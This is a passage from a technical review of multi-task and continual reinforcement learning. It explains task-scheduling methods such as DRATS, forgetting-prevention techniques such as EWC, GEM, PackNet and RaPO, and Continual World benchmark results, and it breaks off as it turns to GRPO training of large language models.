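Sampling tasks equally does not guarantee that an agent will learn them equally. The smallest example in *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) has two situations and two actions. The agent knows which situation it is in, and it gets a reward of 1 for choosing action 1 in the first or action 2 in the second. Its network has one parameter for each situation and a shared parameter that favours action 1 in both, which helps in the first situation and hurts in the second.

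Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of choosing correctly, and write a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). When the agent follows the gradient of J₁ + J₂, the two scores change at the rates

J₁: a(2a − b)

J₂: b(2b − a).

At J₁ = 0.05 and J₂ = 0.2, J₁ falls at a rate of 0.003 while J₂ rises at 0.044, so the average improves even as the weaker skill gets worse. Once J₂ is close to 1, b is nearly zero and J₁ recovers at a rate of 2a². That rate is 0.0045 if J₁ is still 0.05, but only 0.0002 if J₁ has dropped to 0.01. The agent spends a long time on a plateau before it learns the first situation.

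Recovery is slow because a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data. Both situations come up equally often, but an agent that almost never picks the right action in one of them almost never sees a reward there, so it has little to learn from. In supervised learning, the corresponding factor is 1 − J instead of J(1 − J), so low scores produce the strongest updates and the plateaus disappear. They also disappear when the agent tries actions at random instead of following its policy, or when each situation has separate weights. With eight situations, most runs learned the last few one at a time, and each plateau was much longer than the one before.

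In this example the agent eventually learns both situations, so the loss is temporary unless training stops too soon. Schaul and colleagues also caution that plateaus are not universal in deep reinforcement learning, and that some agents trained on many tasks show none. However, the effect could be stronger in larger environments, because an agent tends to spend its time where it already earns rewards.

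### Practising what is furthest from its target

DRATS, the method that Corrado and colleagues propose, starts from a requirement for each task instead of an average. Each task has a target return T_i, and the agent should find a policy with J_i(π) ≥ T_i on all of them. The return gap is the amount by which it falls short,

g_i = max(T_i − J_i(π), 0),

and the objective is to make the largest gap as small as possible. Exceeding the target on one task cannot pay for a shortfall on another, because a gap never goes below zero.

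This objective also gives a rule for choosing which tasks to practise. The average gap under sampling probabilities q, q₁g₁ + … + q_kg_k, is largest when all the probability is on the task with the largest gap. Minimising the largest gap is therefore the same as minimising the average gap under the worst possible choice of q. But practising only the worst task would work poorly, because the worst task keeps changing, and the agent would have no guarantee of improving on the other tasks and no fresh episodes from which to estimate their gaps.

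DRATS therefore adds a penalty for moving far from equal sampling, and chooses q to maximise

q₁g₁ + … + q_kg_k − (1/η) × KL(q ‖ equal sampling).

Setting the derivative with respect to each q_i equal to a common constant gives log q_i = ηg_i + constant, and so

q_i = exp(ηg_i) / [exp(ηg₁) + … + exp(ηg_k)].

This is the softmax function. The number η controls how sharply practice shifts towards the largest gaps. For three tasks with gaps of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the shares are:

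| η | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

In each round, the agent collects a batch of episodes with the current probabilities and estimates its return on every task. DRATS divides each gap by the difference between the target and the return of a random policy, so that the scale of the rewards doesn't decide the sampling. It then moves q part of the way towards the softmax values, and PPO updates the policy on the batch.

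DRATS sets each task's target to the highest return seen so far, because the ideal target, the highest return the agent could reach, is usually unknown. The gap is then the drop from the agent's own peak, a common measure of forgetting, so a skill that decays gets more practice. If the agent has never solved a task, its peak is misleadingly low. On Meta-World, Corrado and colleagues therefore start each target at 5,000, the maximum reward of 10 on each of 500 steps, and switch to the observed peak once the success rate passes one half.

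One experiment compared DRATS with equal sampling and several other schedulers on six simulated bodies that learn to walk, hop or swim. Only DRATS learned to control both of the hardest bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. It gave the ant 40 to 70 per cent of the practice for the first 50 million steps. The other schedulers gave it about 30 per cent, and neither they nor equal sampling made any progress on it. On the four easier bodies, all the methods did about equally well.

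On MT10, DRATS gained mainly on picking and placing an object, pushing one, and inserting a peg. After 6 million steps on those tasks, its return already exceeded the final return of equal sampling. On MT50, it trained two to three times as much as the other methods on hard tasks such as disassembly, and reached much higher returns on them. It had the highest average return on all three benchmarks and also did better on the worst tasks. In the mazes, it learned fastest even with a separate network for each task, so its advantage there did not depend on transfer.

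DRATS also provably gets close to the smallest possible worst gap, at a rate proportional to 1/√T after T rounds. The proof assumes that the learner does nearly as well as the best fixed policy would have done over the same rounds, which is a strong requirement for a neural network. The result applies to each task's gap averaged over all the rounds, so a skill could disappear and come back without violating it.

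### When solved tasks lose their practice

A task scheduler can bring the forgetting seen in sequential training back into joint training. *Hard Tasks First* (2024) describes a scheduler that prioritises difficult tasks and periodically resets parts of the network to counter a bias towards simple solutions. It reports clear gains on Meta-World. Corrado and colleagues adapted the scheduler to PPO. In their version on MT10, the agent practised the three unsolved tasks with the lowest returns. Once the return on a task passed a threshold, it counted as solved and another task replaced it.

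Performance then collapsed on the tasks that counted as solved. The return on pushing, for example, rose to the threshold and fell once training shifted to other tasks. Pushing then counted as unsolved again, and the agent had to relearn it. The learning curves for pushing, picking and placing, and peg insertion all show a series of peaks and dips. On MT50, the same thing happened with bin picking and basketball. All ten or fifty tasks were nominally in the training set throughout, but the ones that counted as solved had almost no weight.

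This does not show that the original scheduler has the same fault. It was built for algorithms with a replay buffer, which keep training on old episodes of solved tasks, whereas PPO discards its data after each update. Corrado and colleagues also left out the resets and allowed solved tasks to return to the active set because PPO would otherwise forget them.

To limit forgetting, the scheduler gives each of the k tasks a minimum sampling probability of 1/(4k), a quarter of its equal share. On MT10 that is 2.5 per cent, or five episodes in a batch of 200, and on MT50 it is 0.5 per cent, or five in a batch of 1,000. Together, these minimums reserve a quarter of all practice, however many tasks there are. They also keep the gap estimates usable. If a batch contains no episodes of a solved task, that task's estimated return defaults to zero, and the scheduler may move practice back to it unnecessarily.

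They report using this minimum for every method, including the hard-first scheduler, so it was not enough to prevent the collapses. How suddenly a task's share drops also seems to matter. With three active tasks on MT10, the hard-first scheduler would give each about 28 per cent of the practice, then cut a task's share to 2.5 per cent as soon as it counted as solved. DRATS reduces the share gradually. In each round, the new share is roughly the geometric mean of the old share and the softmax value, so a task with a share of 0.4 and a softmax value of 0.025 falls to about 0.1 in the first round. If its return then slips, its gap grows and its share rises again.

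Flashcard programs reduce forgetting in people by spacing out reviews of learned material. Speckmann and Eimer (2025), in *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, tested such schedules on agents, including the Leitner and SuperMemo systems. They found that agents often have forgetting curves like those of humans, but the schedules worked less well for agents than for people.

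### Watching for skills that slip

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. Each task gave the agent five minutes to obtain one of 107 items, such as a sapling or a diamond. Many items require others first. The researchers chose tasks by how fast the agent's success on them was changing.

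For each item, the scheduler kept a fast and a slow running average of the success rate and measured learning progress as the difference between them. About a fifth of the items, those with the most progress, got 90 per cent of the practice, with extra emphasis on items the agent rarely obtained. One version counted only improvements, while the other used the absolute difference, so a fall in success rate from 0.6 to 0.4 counted as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

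Counting only improvements led to repeated cycles of forgetting. If the agent got better at finding saplings, the scheduler set that task more often, so the agent spent more time on the surface and got better at obtaining other surface items too. But it lost the ability to obtain underground items on request, and the schedule did not adjust for this loss. Only 24 of the 107 items are on the surface, so the number of items the agent could obtain dropped sharply. After 1,000 to 2,000 updates, it began to improve on underground items again and recovered quickly, which suggests that much of the skill was still in the network. Schaul and colleagues had warned in 2019 that schedules based on recent progress would strengthen the advantage of whatever the agent learns first.

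Counting declines as well as improvements stopped the cycles, and occasional practice was enough to keep old items. The agent obtained 82 items, compared with 79 for the version that counted only improvements, which was unstable, and about 70 for equal sampling with the same exploration bonus. Each figure comes from a single run, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. An item counted as learned if the agent obtained it in more than 5 per cent of attempts, so its success rate could fall from 90 to 6 per cent without changing the total.

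A scheduler based on learning progress does not prioritise a skill that has been lost completely. The skill's success rate stays at zero, so its learning progress is also zero, even though its return gap is at its largest. The same weakness explains why one such scheduler gave too little training to the humanoid body, where the agent improved slowly but still had a long way to go. Learning progress is the better signal when the agent cannot learn a task at all, because a large return gap would wrongly give that task high priority.

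### What a worst-task objective can cost

Minimising the worst gap can lower the average return. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two objectives and three actions that give returns of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the agent must always take the same action, the best worst-case choice is (1, 1), which averages 1 instead of 1.5. If it can choose at random, it can take each of the first two actions half the time and earn an expected 1.5 on both objectives, without lowering the average. The loss in average return therefore depends on which returns the agent can reach. In the DRATS experiments, the average rose along with the worst results, which suggests that equal sampling had given the agent too little practice on the hard tasks and that a trade-off between tasks was not yet the main limit.

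An impossible task is a more serious danger. Suppose an agent has solved nine of ten tasks and can never improve on the tenth, which keeps a gap of 1. With η = 8, the value used for MT10, the softmax rule would give the impossible task 99.7 per cent of the practice. The minimum share for each of the other nine lowers this to 77.5 per cent, but all of that practice is still wasted. Impossible tasks can easily be included by accident. Kanitscheider and colleagues discovered that their list had included six more items that the agent could not obtain. A task may also be possible only some of the time. If jungle wood is within reach in only a fifth of games, a perfect agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time, so its gap stays at 0.8 against a target of 100 per cent. The hard-first scheduler sets a task aside if the agent makes too little progress after a fixed number of steps, and returns to it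 near the end of training. DRATS has no such rule, although a user can lower the targets.

Targets that are too low cause the opposite error. If an agent is stuck at a return of 1,000 on a task where 5,000 is possible, and its target is its own best result, the gap between return and target is zero, so the task gets too little practice. Corrado and colleagues list this among the limitations of DRATS. The walking tasks have no definition of success that could correct the target, but DRATS still did best on them.

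Even with perfect targets, a worst-task objective doesn't guarantee that a skill is preserved. Suppose an agent with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tasks could move either to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 or to 0.6 on all three. With a target of 0.9 for each task, the largest gap is 0.4 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Minimising the largest gap therefore leads to 0.6 on every task, although this lowers the best score by a third and gives a lower average than the first option. A strong skill can decline without affecting this objective until its own gap becomes the largest.

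## Training objectives that explicitly protect earlier skills

A retention objective aims to keep earlier skills from declining by comparing the agent's current return on each earlier task with its return when training on that task ended.

### A floor or a penalty

Let π_i be the reference policy saved at the end of task i. One way to protect the old tasks while the agent trains on task k is to set a floor under each of them:

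maximise J_k(π) subject to J_i(π) ≥ J_i(π_i) − ε for every earlier task i,

where ε is the largest loss the designer will accept. The alternative is to subtract a penalty for losses:

maximise J_k(π) − λ × Σ_{i<k} max(J_i(π_i) − J_i(π), 0).

For the agent that can move from scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, suppose the first task is old and the other two are new. The penalised score is then the sum of its returns on the new tasks minus λ times the drop in its return on the old task.

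| Scores | Average | Allowed with ε = 0.1 | Penalised score, λ = 1 | Penalised score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 (current) | 0.40 | yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.67 | yes | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 | no | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The last policy has the highest average return, but the floor rules it out because 0.3 is below 0.8, however much the policy gains on the new tasks. With the penalty, the agent keeps its first skill only if λ is above about 1.17, so it still gives up that skill at λ = 1.

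The "max" in the penalty stops an improvement on one old task from cancelling a loss on another. Without it, setting λ = 1 makes the objective equivalent to the plain average over all the tasks. The reference score also has to stay fixed. If the designer measured each loss from the start of the current stage, a drop of 0.1 per stage would pass every check, and a score of 0.9 could fall to 0.1 in eight stages.

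Neither form resolves a real conflict between tasks. In the left-or-right example, where one policy must serve two opposite goals, a floor of 0.9 on the first task limits the second to 0.1.

In *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, Qin and Zhao (2026) formulate the floor on earlier returns for a robot that learns to navigate one environment after another. They note that the robot cannot enforce this floor directly because it cannot go back to the old environments to measure its returns. Practical methods therefore replace J_i with a quantity the agent can compute during the new stage.

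### Penalising changes to important weights

The simplest substitute is the distance between the current weights and the old ones. An L2 penalty adds up the squared changes and treats every weight alike. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) charges more for changes to weights that mattered for the old task. Ribeiro, Melo and Dias (2019), in *Multi-task Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write the penalty as

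λ (θ − θ*)ᵀ F (θ − θ*),

where θ* holds the weights at the end of the old task and F is the Fisher information matrix. Most implementations keep only the diagonal of F, which gives one importance value per weight. To estimate it, the agent takes samples from the old task and averages the squared derivative of the log-probability of its actions with respect to that weight. For small changes, half of (θ − θ*)ᵀF(θ − θ*) approximates the KL divergence between the old and new policies on the old task's inputs, the quantity that bounds the loss of return there.

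The two returns J₁ = −½x² and J₂ = −½(y − 2x)² illustrate the benefit of importance values. After task 1 the weights are at (0, −3), and training on task 2 without protection lowers J₁ from 0 to −0.72. Since J₁ depends only on x, let the importance be 1 for x and 0 for y. For any positive λ, training on J₂ − λx² then ends at (0, 0), where both returns reach their maximum of 0. An L2 penalty also pulls y back towards −3, although task 1 doesn't depend on y. With λ = 1, both returns end at −0.37. With λ = 10, J₁ ends at −0.03, but J₂ improves only from −4.5 to −2.88.

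EWC works perfectly here because J₁ is an exact parabola and each weight affects it separately. In a neural network, the Fisher values describe only the region near the old weights. The diagonal version also penalises pairs of weight changes that cancel out and leave the old behaviour intact. It needs little storage, though, because the agent keeps only a copy of the old weights and one importance value per weight, and can then delete the old data.

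Ribeiro and colleagues tested EWC on an agent that had learned two Atari shooting games together, Space Invaders and Demon Attack, and then trained for 50,000 episodes on a third, Phoenix. Without the penalty, the agent forgot both earlier games. EWC prevented much of this forgetting, and the agent did about as well on Phoenix as it did without the penalty. The penalty applied only to the layers that the games shared, and each agent was trained only once.

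### Constraining each update with stored examples

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced for image classifiers in 2017, keeps some examples from every earlier task. At each step it computes the new task's gradient g and, from the stored examples, a gradient g_i for each old task at the current weights. If g · g_i is zero or more for every old task, the agent applies g. Otherwise it applies the vector closest to g whose dot product with every g_i is zero or more. This is a first-order version of the floor with ε = 0.

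In the two-weight example, GEM cannot block the first step, because the gradient of J₁ at (0, −3) is zero. A step with α = 0.1 takes the weights to (−0.6, −2.7). There the gradients are (0.6, 0) for task 1 and (−3, 1.5) for task 2, so GEM removes the first component of the update, and only y changes from then on. Training ends with J₁ at −0.18 instead of −0.72. With α = 0.01, the loss would be about 0.002. GEM prevents further damage but doesn't repair earlier damage, because it never moves the weights to improve an old task.

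Each step needs a gradient for every old task, so the computation per step grows with the length of the sequence. A-GEM needs less computation because it compares g with one average gradient over all the stored examples. This brings back the weakness of averages, because an update's benefit to one old task can offset its harm to another. In reinforcement learning, both versions also depend on how well a few stored experiences represent each old task's gradient.

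### Replaying experience and copying old behaviour

Replay mixes stored experience from earlier tasks with new experience in each training batch. CLEAR, a replay method that Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues published in 2019, gives less weight to stored actions that the current policy would rarely choose. Two terms in its loss also keep the agent's action probabilities and value estimates on stored states close to those saved with the experience. The agent can discard stored experience at random to limit memory, and it doesn't need to know when the task changes.

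Replay can fail badly if the agent simply runs its usual algorithm on old data. The critic learns partly from its own estimate of the value of the current policy's next action. Suppose the policy has drifted and now pushes the drawer instead of pulling it. If the stored recordings contain only pulling, they can't correct an overestimate of the value of pushing, and the policy learns to push even more. An agent that could still practise on the drawer would push it and find that this fails.

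Behaviour cloning constrains only the policy, not the critic. At the end of each task, the agent saves a sample of states along with its action probabilities in them. During later training, it adds a penalty equal to λ times the average KL divergence between the saved and current probabilities on those states. The agent therefore retains old skills through supervised learning, with the saved probabilities as targets. This requires keeping old data, which privacy rules may forbid. Cloning also preserves the old policy's mistakes and gives no direct protection in states missing from the sample.

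### Reserving weights for each task

PackNet sets aside part of the network for each task. The agent trains on task 1, keeps the most important weights, and sets the others to zero. It briefly retrains the weights it kept, then freezes them. While learning task 2, the agent can use the frozen weights but can change only the others. When it returns to task 1, it switches off the weights it trained for later tasks.

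The task 1 policy therefore computes exactly what it did before, so the floor holds with ε = 0 without anyone measuring J₁ again. However, PackNet requires the identity of the current task. It also requires the length of the sequence in advance, because it gives each task a fixed share of the weights. With twenty tasks and equal shares, each gets 5 per cent of the network. Later training can never improve the weights it has frozen.

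### The Continual World benchmark

Wołczyk and colleagues built Continual World in 2021 to compare such methods on a simulated robot arm. They chose ten tasks from Meta-World, including hammering a nail, closing a tap, pulling a stick and unplugging a peg. They avoided tasks that were too easy or too hard to learn in a million steps, and chose an order in which transfer between tasks varied widely. CW10 runs through this sequence once, and CW20 runs through it twice. The agent trains with SAC, an actor-critic algorithm. It has a separate output head for each task, and it empties its replay buffer at every task switch unless the method being tested keeps old data.

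The table gives results on CW20. The last row is from *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues, 2022), and the others are from 2021. Fine-tuning means training on each task in turn with no protection, and Perfect Memory means running SAC on all past experience. The benchmark averages forgetting over all twenty tasks, so the final score plus forgetting equals the average score just after training on each task.

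| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Success just after training | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| ClonEx-SAC (2022) | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

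Agents trained with fine-tuning learned most tasks but retained almost none, finishing at 5 per cent. EWC reached 60 per cent. PackNet reached 80 per cent, which was better than agents trained on all the tasks jointly. A-GEM was hard to tune, and its best settings performed much like no protection.

### No forgetting and poor transfer

L2 and PackNet both forgot almost nothing, but PackNet's final success was nearly twice as high because L2 learned less. L2 held the weights so close to their old values that the agent reached only 45 per cent on each new task, compared with 78 per cent for fine-tuning. Its forward transfer of −0.71 means that it learned much more slowly than an agent trained from scratch. If the agent trained from scratch averaged 0.5 over its training on a task, L2 would have averaged about 0.15. Perfect Memory also forgot little because it had learned very little.

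Even the better methods benefited little from earlier training. CW20 goes through the same ten tasks twice, yet on the second pass PackNet's transfer fell from 0.21 to 0.17 and fine-tuning's from 0.32 to 0.08. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the networks had lost plasticity, or that the retention methods interfered with exploration.

They also show that forgetting can hurt new learning. They took three tasks, A, B and C, where learning A first helps with C but learning B first helps less or even hurts. An agent that learned A, B and C in that order should do at least as well on C as one that skipped B. But learning B reduced the benefit from A, even with retention methods, including PackNet, which leaves the weights for A untouched. A skill can therefore survive in the network without helping the agent learn the next task.

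To find out what produces transfer, the 2022 study trained agents on all 100 ordered pairs of the ten tasks and carried over one part of the agent at a time. Carrying over the critic gave an average forward transfer of 0.20, compared with 0.09 for using the old policy to explore and 0.06 for the actor. All three together gave 0.35, the sum of the separate effects. Although the critic contributed most to transfer, EWC, L2 and behaviour cloning all did worse once the penalty for changing it was strong enough to have an effect. With cloning, success on CW10 fell from 0.82 to 0.77 at a coefficient of 0.001 and further at higher ones. The critic is only needed while the agent is learning, so it can adapt freely to each new task.

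ClonEx-SAC combines these findings. It clones only the actor and leaves the critic unrestricted. At the start of each task it tries all its old output heads, then collects the first data with the one that got the highest return, instead of taking SAC's usual 10,000 random steps. Cloning alone reached 83 per cent on CW20 with a transfer of 0.36, and the better exploration raised these figures to 87 per cent and 0.54.

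EWC's results also depend on how the agent explores. In the 2022 runs, ordinary EWC finished CW20 at 60 per cent with a transfer of −0.14. When the agent explored with its best old head, EWC reached 71 per cent with a transfer of +0.28. Some of the poor performance that seemed to come from protecting old weights was therefore caused by starting every task with random movements.

### Results on the benchmark since 2022

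Later work has raised these scores, including the earlier best of 87 per cent. SSDE, the method in *Mastering Continual Reinforcement Learning through Fine-Grained Sparse Network Allocation* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025), builds on PackNet and reached 95 per cent on CW10 and 87 per cent on CW20, with no forgetting and no stored experience from old tasks. It uses a text description of each task to choose which neurons the task will use, so similar tasks share more of them, and it reserves extra neurons for the new task alone.

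SSDE also tries to limit the loss of plasticity. It freezes only trained weights, whereas PackNet-like methods often freeze every weight leading into a used neuron, including untrained ones. A separate coefficient controls how strongly the frozen weights influence the output, because they can otherwise outweigh the few that are still free. SSDE also periodically resets neurons that barely respond when the network's inputs change. Success on CW10 fell from 95 to 80 per cent without the finer freezing and allocation, and to 85 per cent without the resets. Choosing the sub-network took 11 seconds per task, compared with 422 for PackNet.

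SSDE scored higher than ClonEx-SAC on the ten tasks (95 against 86 per cent) but showed less transfer (0.30 against 0.44). The two methods tied on CW20, although its second pass only repeats earlier tasks. SSDE treats each repeated task as a new one and uses up capacity on it. With Meta-World's newer reward functions, SSDE scored 87 per cent on the ten tasks and PackNet 82, so part of SSDE's advantage depends on the version of the benchmark.

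He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning*, separate learning a skill from storing it. A separate teacher policy learns each task by reinforcement learning, and one student learns to copy the teachers' actions, one group of teachers at a time. The student keeps a small, varied selection of old demonstrations and adds new sub-networks when the existing ones are all in heavy use. It scored 90.8 per cent on CW10 and 93.2 per cent on CW20, with almost no forgetting, while separate models for each stage scored 93.3 per cent on CW20. These scores are not directly comparable with those of ClonEx-SAC, because the teachers need their own training data and the student never has to explore.

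He and colleagues also ran a harder test with 25 Meta-World tasks in five groups, where the teachers averaged 81.6 per cent.

| Student | Final success | Change on earlier tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.4% | +2.3 |
| Stored demonstrations, no added sub-networks | 57.2% | −11.0 |
| Added sub-networks, no stored demonstrations | 28.0% | −51.3 |

Extra capacity barely improved retention without old data. Old data alone preserved much more, but a network of fixed size still lost part of what it had learned.

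### A reward for staying close to the old policy

Retention can also be part of the reward. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to recognise new classes of object in stages, without access to images from earlier stages. They used GRPO, which scores the model's answers to a prompt as a group.

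Lou and colleagues first found that answers earning the same reward differed widely in how far they had drifted from the previous task's policy, a difference that GRPO ignores. They then took groups in which every answer was correct and found that rewarding only the low-drift answers reduced forgetting, while rewarding only the high-drift answers made it worse.

Their method, RaPO, turns this into a graded reward. For an answer y of m tokens, the drift is

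D(y) = max((1/m) × Σ_s [log π(y_s) − log π_ref(y_s)], 0),

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the end of the previous task, and each probability is conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The total reward is

R(y) = R_task(y) + λ × exp(−α × D(y)),

with λ = 0.5 and α = 20. The "max" keeps the model from earning extra reward by writing answers it considers less likely than the old model did.

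Suppose two answers are correct and in the right format, so each earns a task reward of 2, but their drifts are 0.01 and 0.05. Plain GRPO treats them equally. Under RaPO their rewards are 2.41 and 2.18, so the update favours the one closer to the old policy. A wrong answer in the right format earns 1 for the task and at most 0.5 for retention, so it can never score higher than a correct one.

RaPO also changes how GRPO scales its updates. GRPO divides each answer's score by the spread of rewards, which is small when the model has nearly mastered a task and jumps when a new task begins. RaPO instead divides by a running average of this spread, which it carries over from task to task.

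The main experiment divided 200 classes from the ImageNet-R image dataset into ten tasks, with five labelled examples per class. The model had two billion parameters. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best earlier accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, in sequence | 64.5% | 39.8 |
| GRPO, in sequence | 74.7% | 20.0 |
| GRPO with the running average only | 79.4% | 13.2 |
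| GRPO with the retention reward only | 82.6% | 8.4 |
| RaPO | 85.9% | 4.7 |
| GRPO on all tasks jointly | 91.5% | – |

RaPO removed about three-quarters of GRPO's forgetting and closed two-thirds of the gap to joint training, without requiring lower accuracy on new tasks. On ImageNet-A, a harder image set, RaPO still lost 20.2 points to forgetting, compared with 28.9 for GRPO, and finished at 44.6 per cent, while joint training reached 69.8 per cent.

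The bound on lost return applies to drift on old prompts, but RaPO computes drift on answers to the new task's prompts. RaPO probably works as well as it does because the tasks are similar. They all ask for the class of an object in a picture, and each prompt lists every class name the model has met so far. If a cookery task followed a mathematics task, drift on the new prompts might be a much weaker signal of drift on the old ones. Lou and colleagues do not formally claim that RaPO prevents forgetting, and their theory covers only the stability of the optimisation.

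### Keeping seventy skills in a world model

Most work on retention adds one task at a time to an agent that knows only a few. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention*, started with an agent trained on 70 control tasks and added ten more at once. The agent was a world model with 5 million parameters, which predicted the consequences of its actions and used the predictions to plan. It was allowed 100,000 steps per new task and could not practise the old tasks.

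Several parts of a world model can forget. An encoder turns observations into an internal state, a dynamics network predicts the next state, a reward network predicts the reward, a value network estimates the future return, and a policy proposes actions to the planner. If the policy still proposes the right movement for opening a drawer but the reward network no longer predicts the right reward for an open drawer, the planner can reject that movement.

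The paper's method, MACR, stores the four best recorded runs for every old task, which is 400 steps per task and 28,000 in total. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the target outputs for these steps. During training, five extra losses, one for each part of the model, keep the new encoder, dynamics, reward, value and policy outputs close to these targets. The fixed targets avoid the problem with ordinary replay, where the value network learns from its own shifting estimates.

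MACR also restricts how the weights can change. It factors each selected weight matrix W into U Σ Vᵀ, where U and V contain the matrix's directions and Σ contains their strengths. It then freezes U and V and trains only a matrix of equal or smaller size in place of Σ. At the start of a new task, the agent takes 500 random steps and looks for the old tasks whose internal codes best predict what happened, picking one code for dynamics and another for rewards and control. When learning to close a box, for example, it might reuse the dynamics code from placing an object past a wall and the control code from opening a tap.

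The table shows how much of the original average score on the 70 old tasks each method kept.

| Method | Share of the old score kept |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 34.6% |
| Replay of the stored runs | 42.0% |
| EWC | 86.0% |
| MACR | 93.5% |

Replay learned the new tasks well but lost more than half of the old score, even though it used the same amount of stored data as MACR. EWC kept most of the old skills but learned little on the new tasks, probably because both sets of tasks needed the same weights. Without the five copying losses, MACR's score on the old tasks fell from 43.5 to 17.1, while its score on the new tasks fell only from 73.4 to 68.7. Letting the weights move freely also lowered the old score, to 28.3, but the reason is less clear. When U and V are square and complete, the trained matrix can still produce any W, so the factoring alone doesn't restrict those layers. MACR also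 freezes the model's remaining parameters, which may explain part of the gain.

Because the score is a mean over 70 tasks, a 6.5 per cent loss could be a slight decline on every task or the complete loss of four skills with average scores. The original score was also only about 46 out of 100, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would preserve the skills of an agent that had mastered its tasks.

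### What protection costs

Retention methods use memory and computation that usually grow with the number of tasks. EWC can keep its storage constant by summing importance values across tasks, but the sum leaves fewer weights free to change. Methods that store data may need only a little of it. He et al. found that about ten of 120 demonstrations were enough to preserve an old robot skill well, provided they covered varied behaviour. But even small amounts of data per task add up, and the data must be legal and practical to keep.

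Searching through old skills also takes more steps as the number of tasks grows. ClonEx-SAC tries every old policy before it starts on a new task, which takes few steps with nine policies. Shen and colleagues adapted the method to their 70-task agent and found that running every old policy for one full episode took 35,000 steps for each new locomotion or balancing task, compared with a learning budget of only 100,000.

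Most methods also depend on known task boundaries, which determine when EWC saves the old weights, behaviour cloning records the old policy, PackNet freezes weights, and RaPO replaces its reference. A robot in a home gets no such signal when its owner rearranges the kitchen. If it saves its reference after the skill has started to decay, it will preserve the damaged version. The agents in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) learned six robot-arm tasks in sequence, and the proposed world model received no signal when the task changed. However, the agents still received the correct reward function for each task, so they didn't have to infer the new goal.

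Choosing λ or ε is difficult because too little protection lets the agent lose the old skill, while too much makes it learn new tasks poorly, like the L2 agent on Continual World. RaPO is fairly tolerant of the choice of λ, with final accuracy between 84.2 and 85.9 per cent for values from 0.2 to 1. However, a larger λ did not always reduce forgetting, which was 4.7 points at λ = 0.5 and 6.5 at λ = 1.

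A setting that works in one system may fail in another. EWC scored 66 per cent on CW10 in its original tests, with hardly any forgetting. When He and colleagues used it to protect their student network, the student scored 17 per cent and forgot most of what it had learned. This may be partly because the student had one output for all tasks instead of a separate head for each.

ε has a clearer meaning, because a designer can decide that a drawer success rate of 80 per cent is good enough. But none of the substitutes measures success on the drawer, so ε has to become a limit on KL divergence or weight changes. A limit strict enough to guarantee the 80 per cent may also rule out harmless changes that the new task needs.

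On Continual World, Wołczyk and colleagues tried several protection strengths for each method and kept the one with the highest final average success over the whole sequence. A robot still learning its third task cannot choose this way, because the final average depends on seventeen tasks it has not yet seen. Choosing by average can also favour a weaker penalty under which the robot loses one old skill, if success on the other tasks rises enough.

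## Sequential reinforcement learning in large pretrained models

The agents on Continual World learned every skill from scratch, so their designers had a complete list of the skills they could forget. Large language models start reinforcement learning after pretraining on vast amounts of text, and vision-language models have also learned from images. These models can already answer science questions, write code, follow instructions and read charts. Developers then train them on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results. Most of the models' earlier skills play no part in these tasks, so those skills have zero weight in the objective from the first step, and nobody has a full list of them.

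GRPO, which compares a group of the model's answers to each prompt, gives an answer with reward r (usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong) the advantage

A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far it can usefully shift the probability of any one token. GSPO, a newer algorithm, applies that limit to the probability of the whole answer, adjusted for its length, which makes training more stable. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing.

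### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

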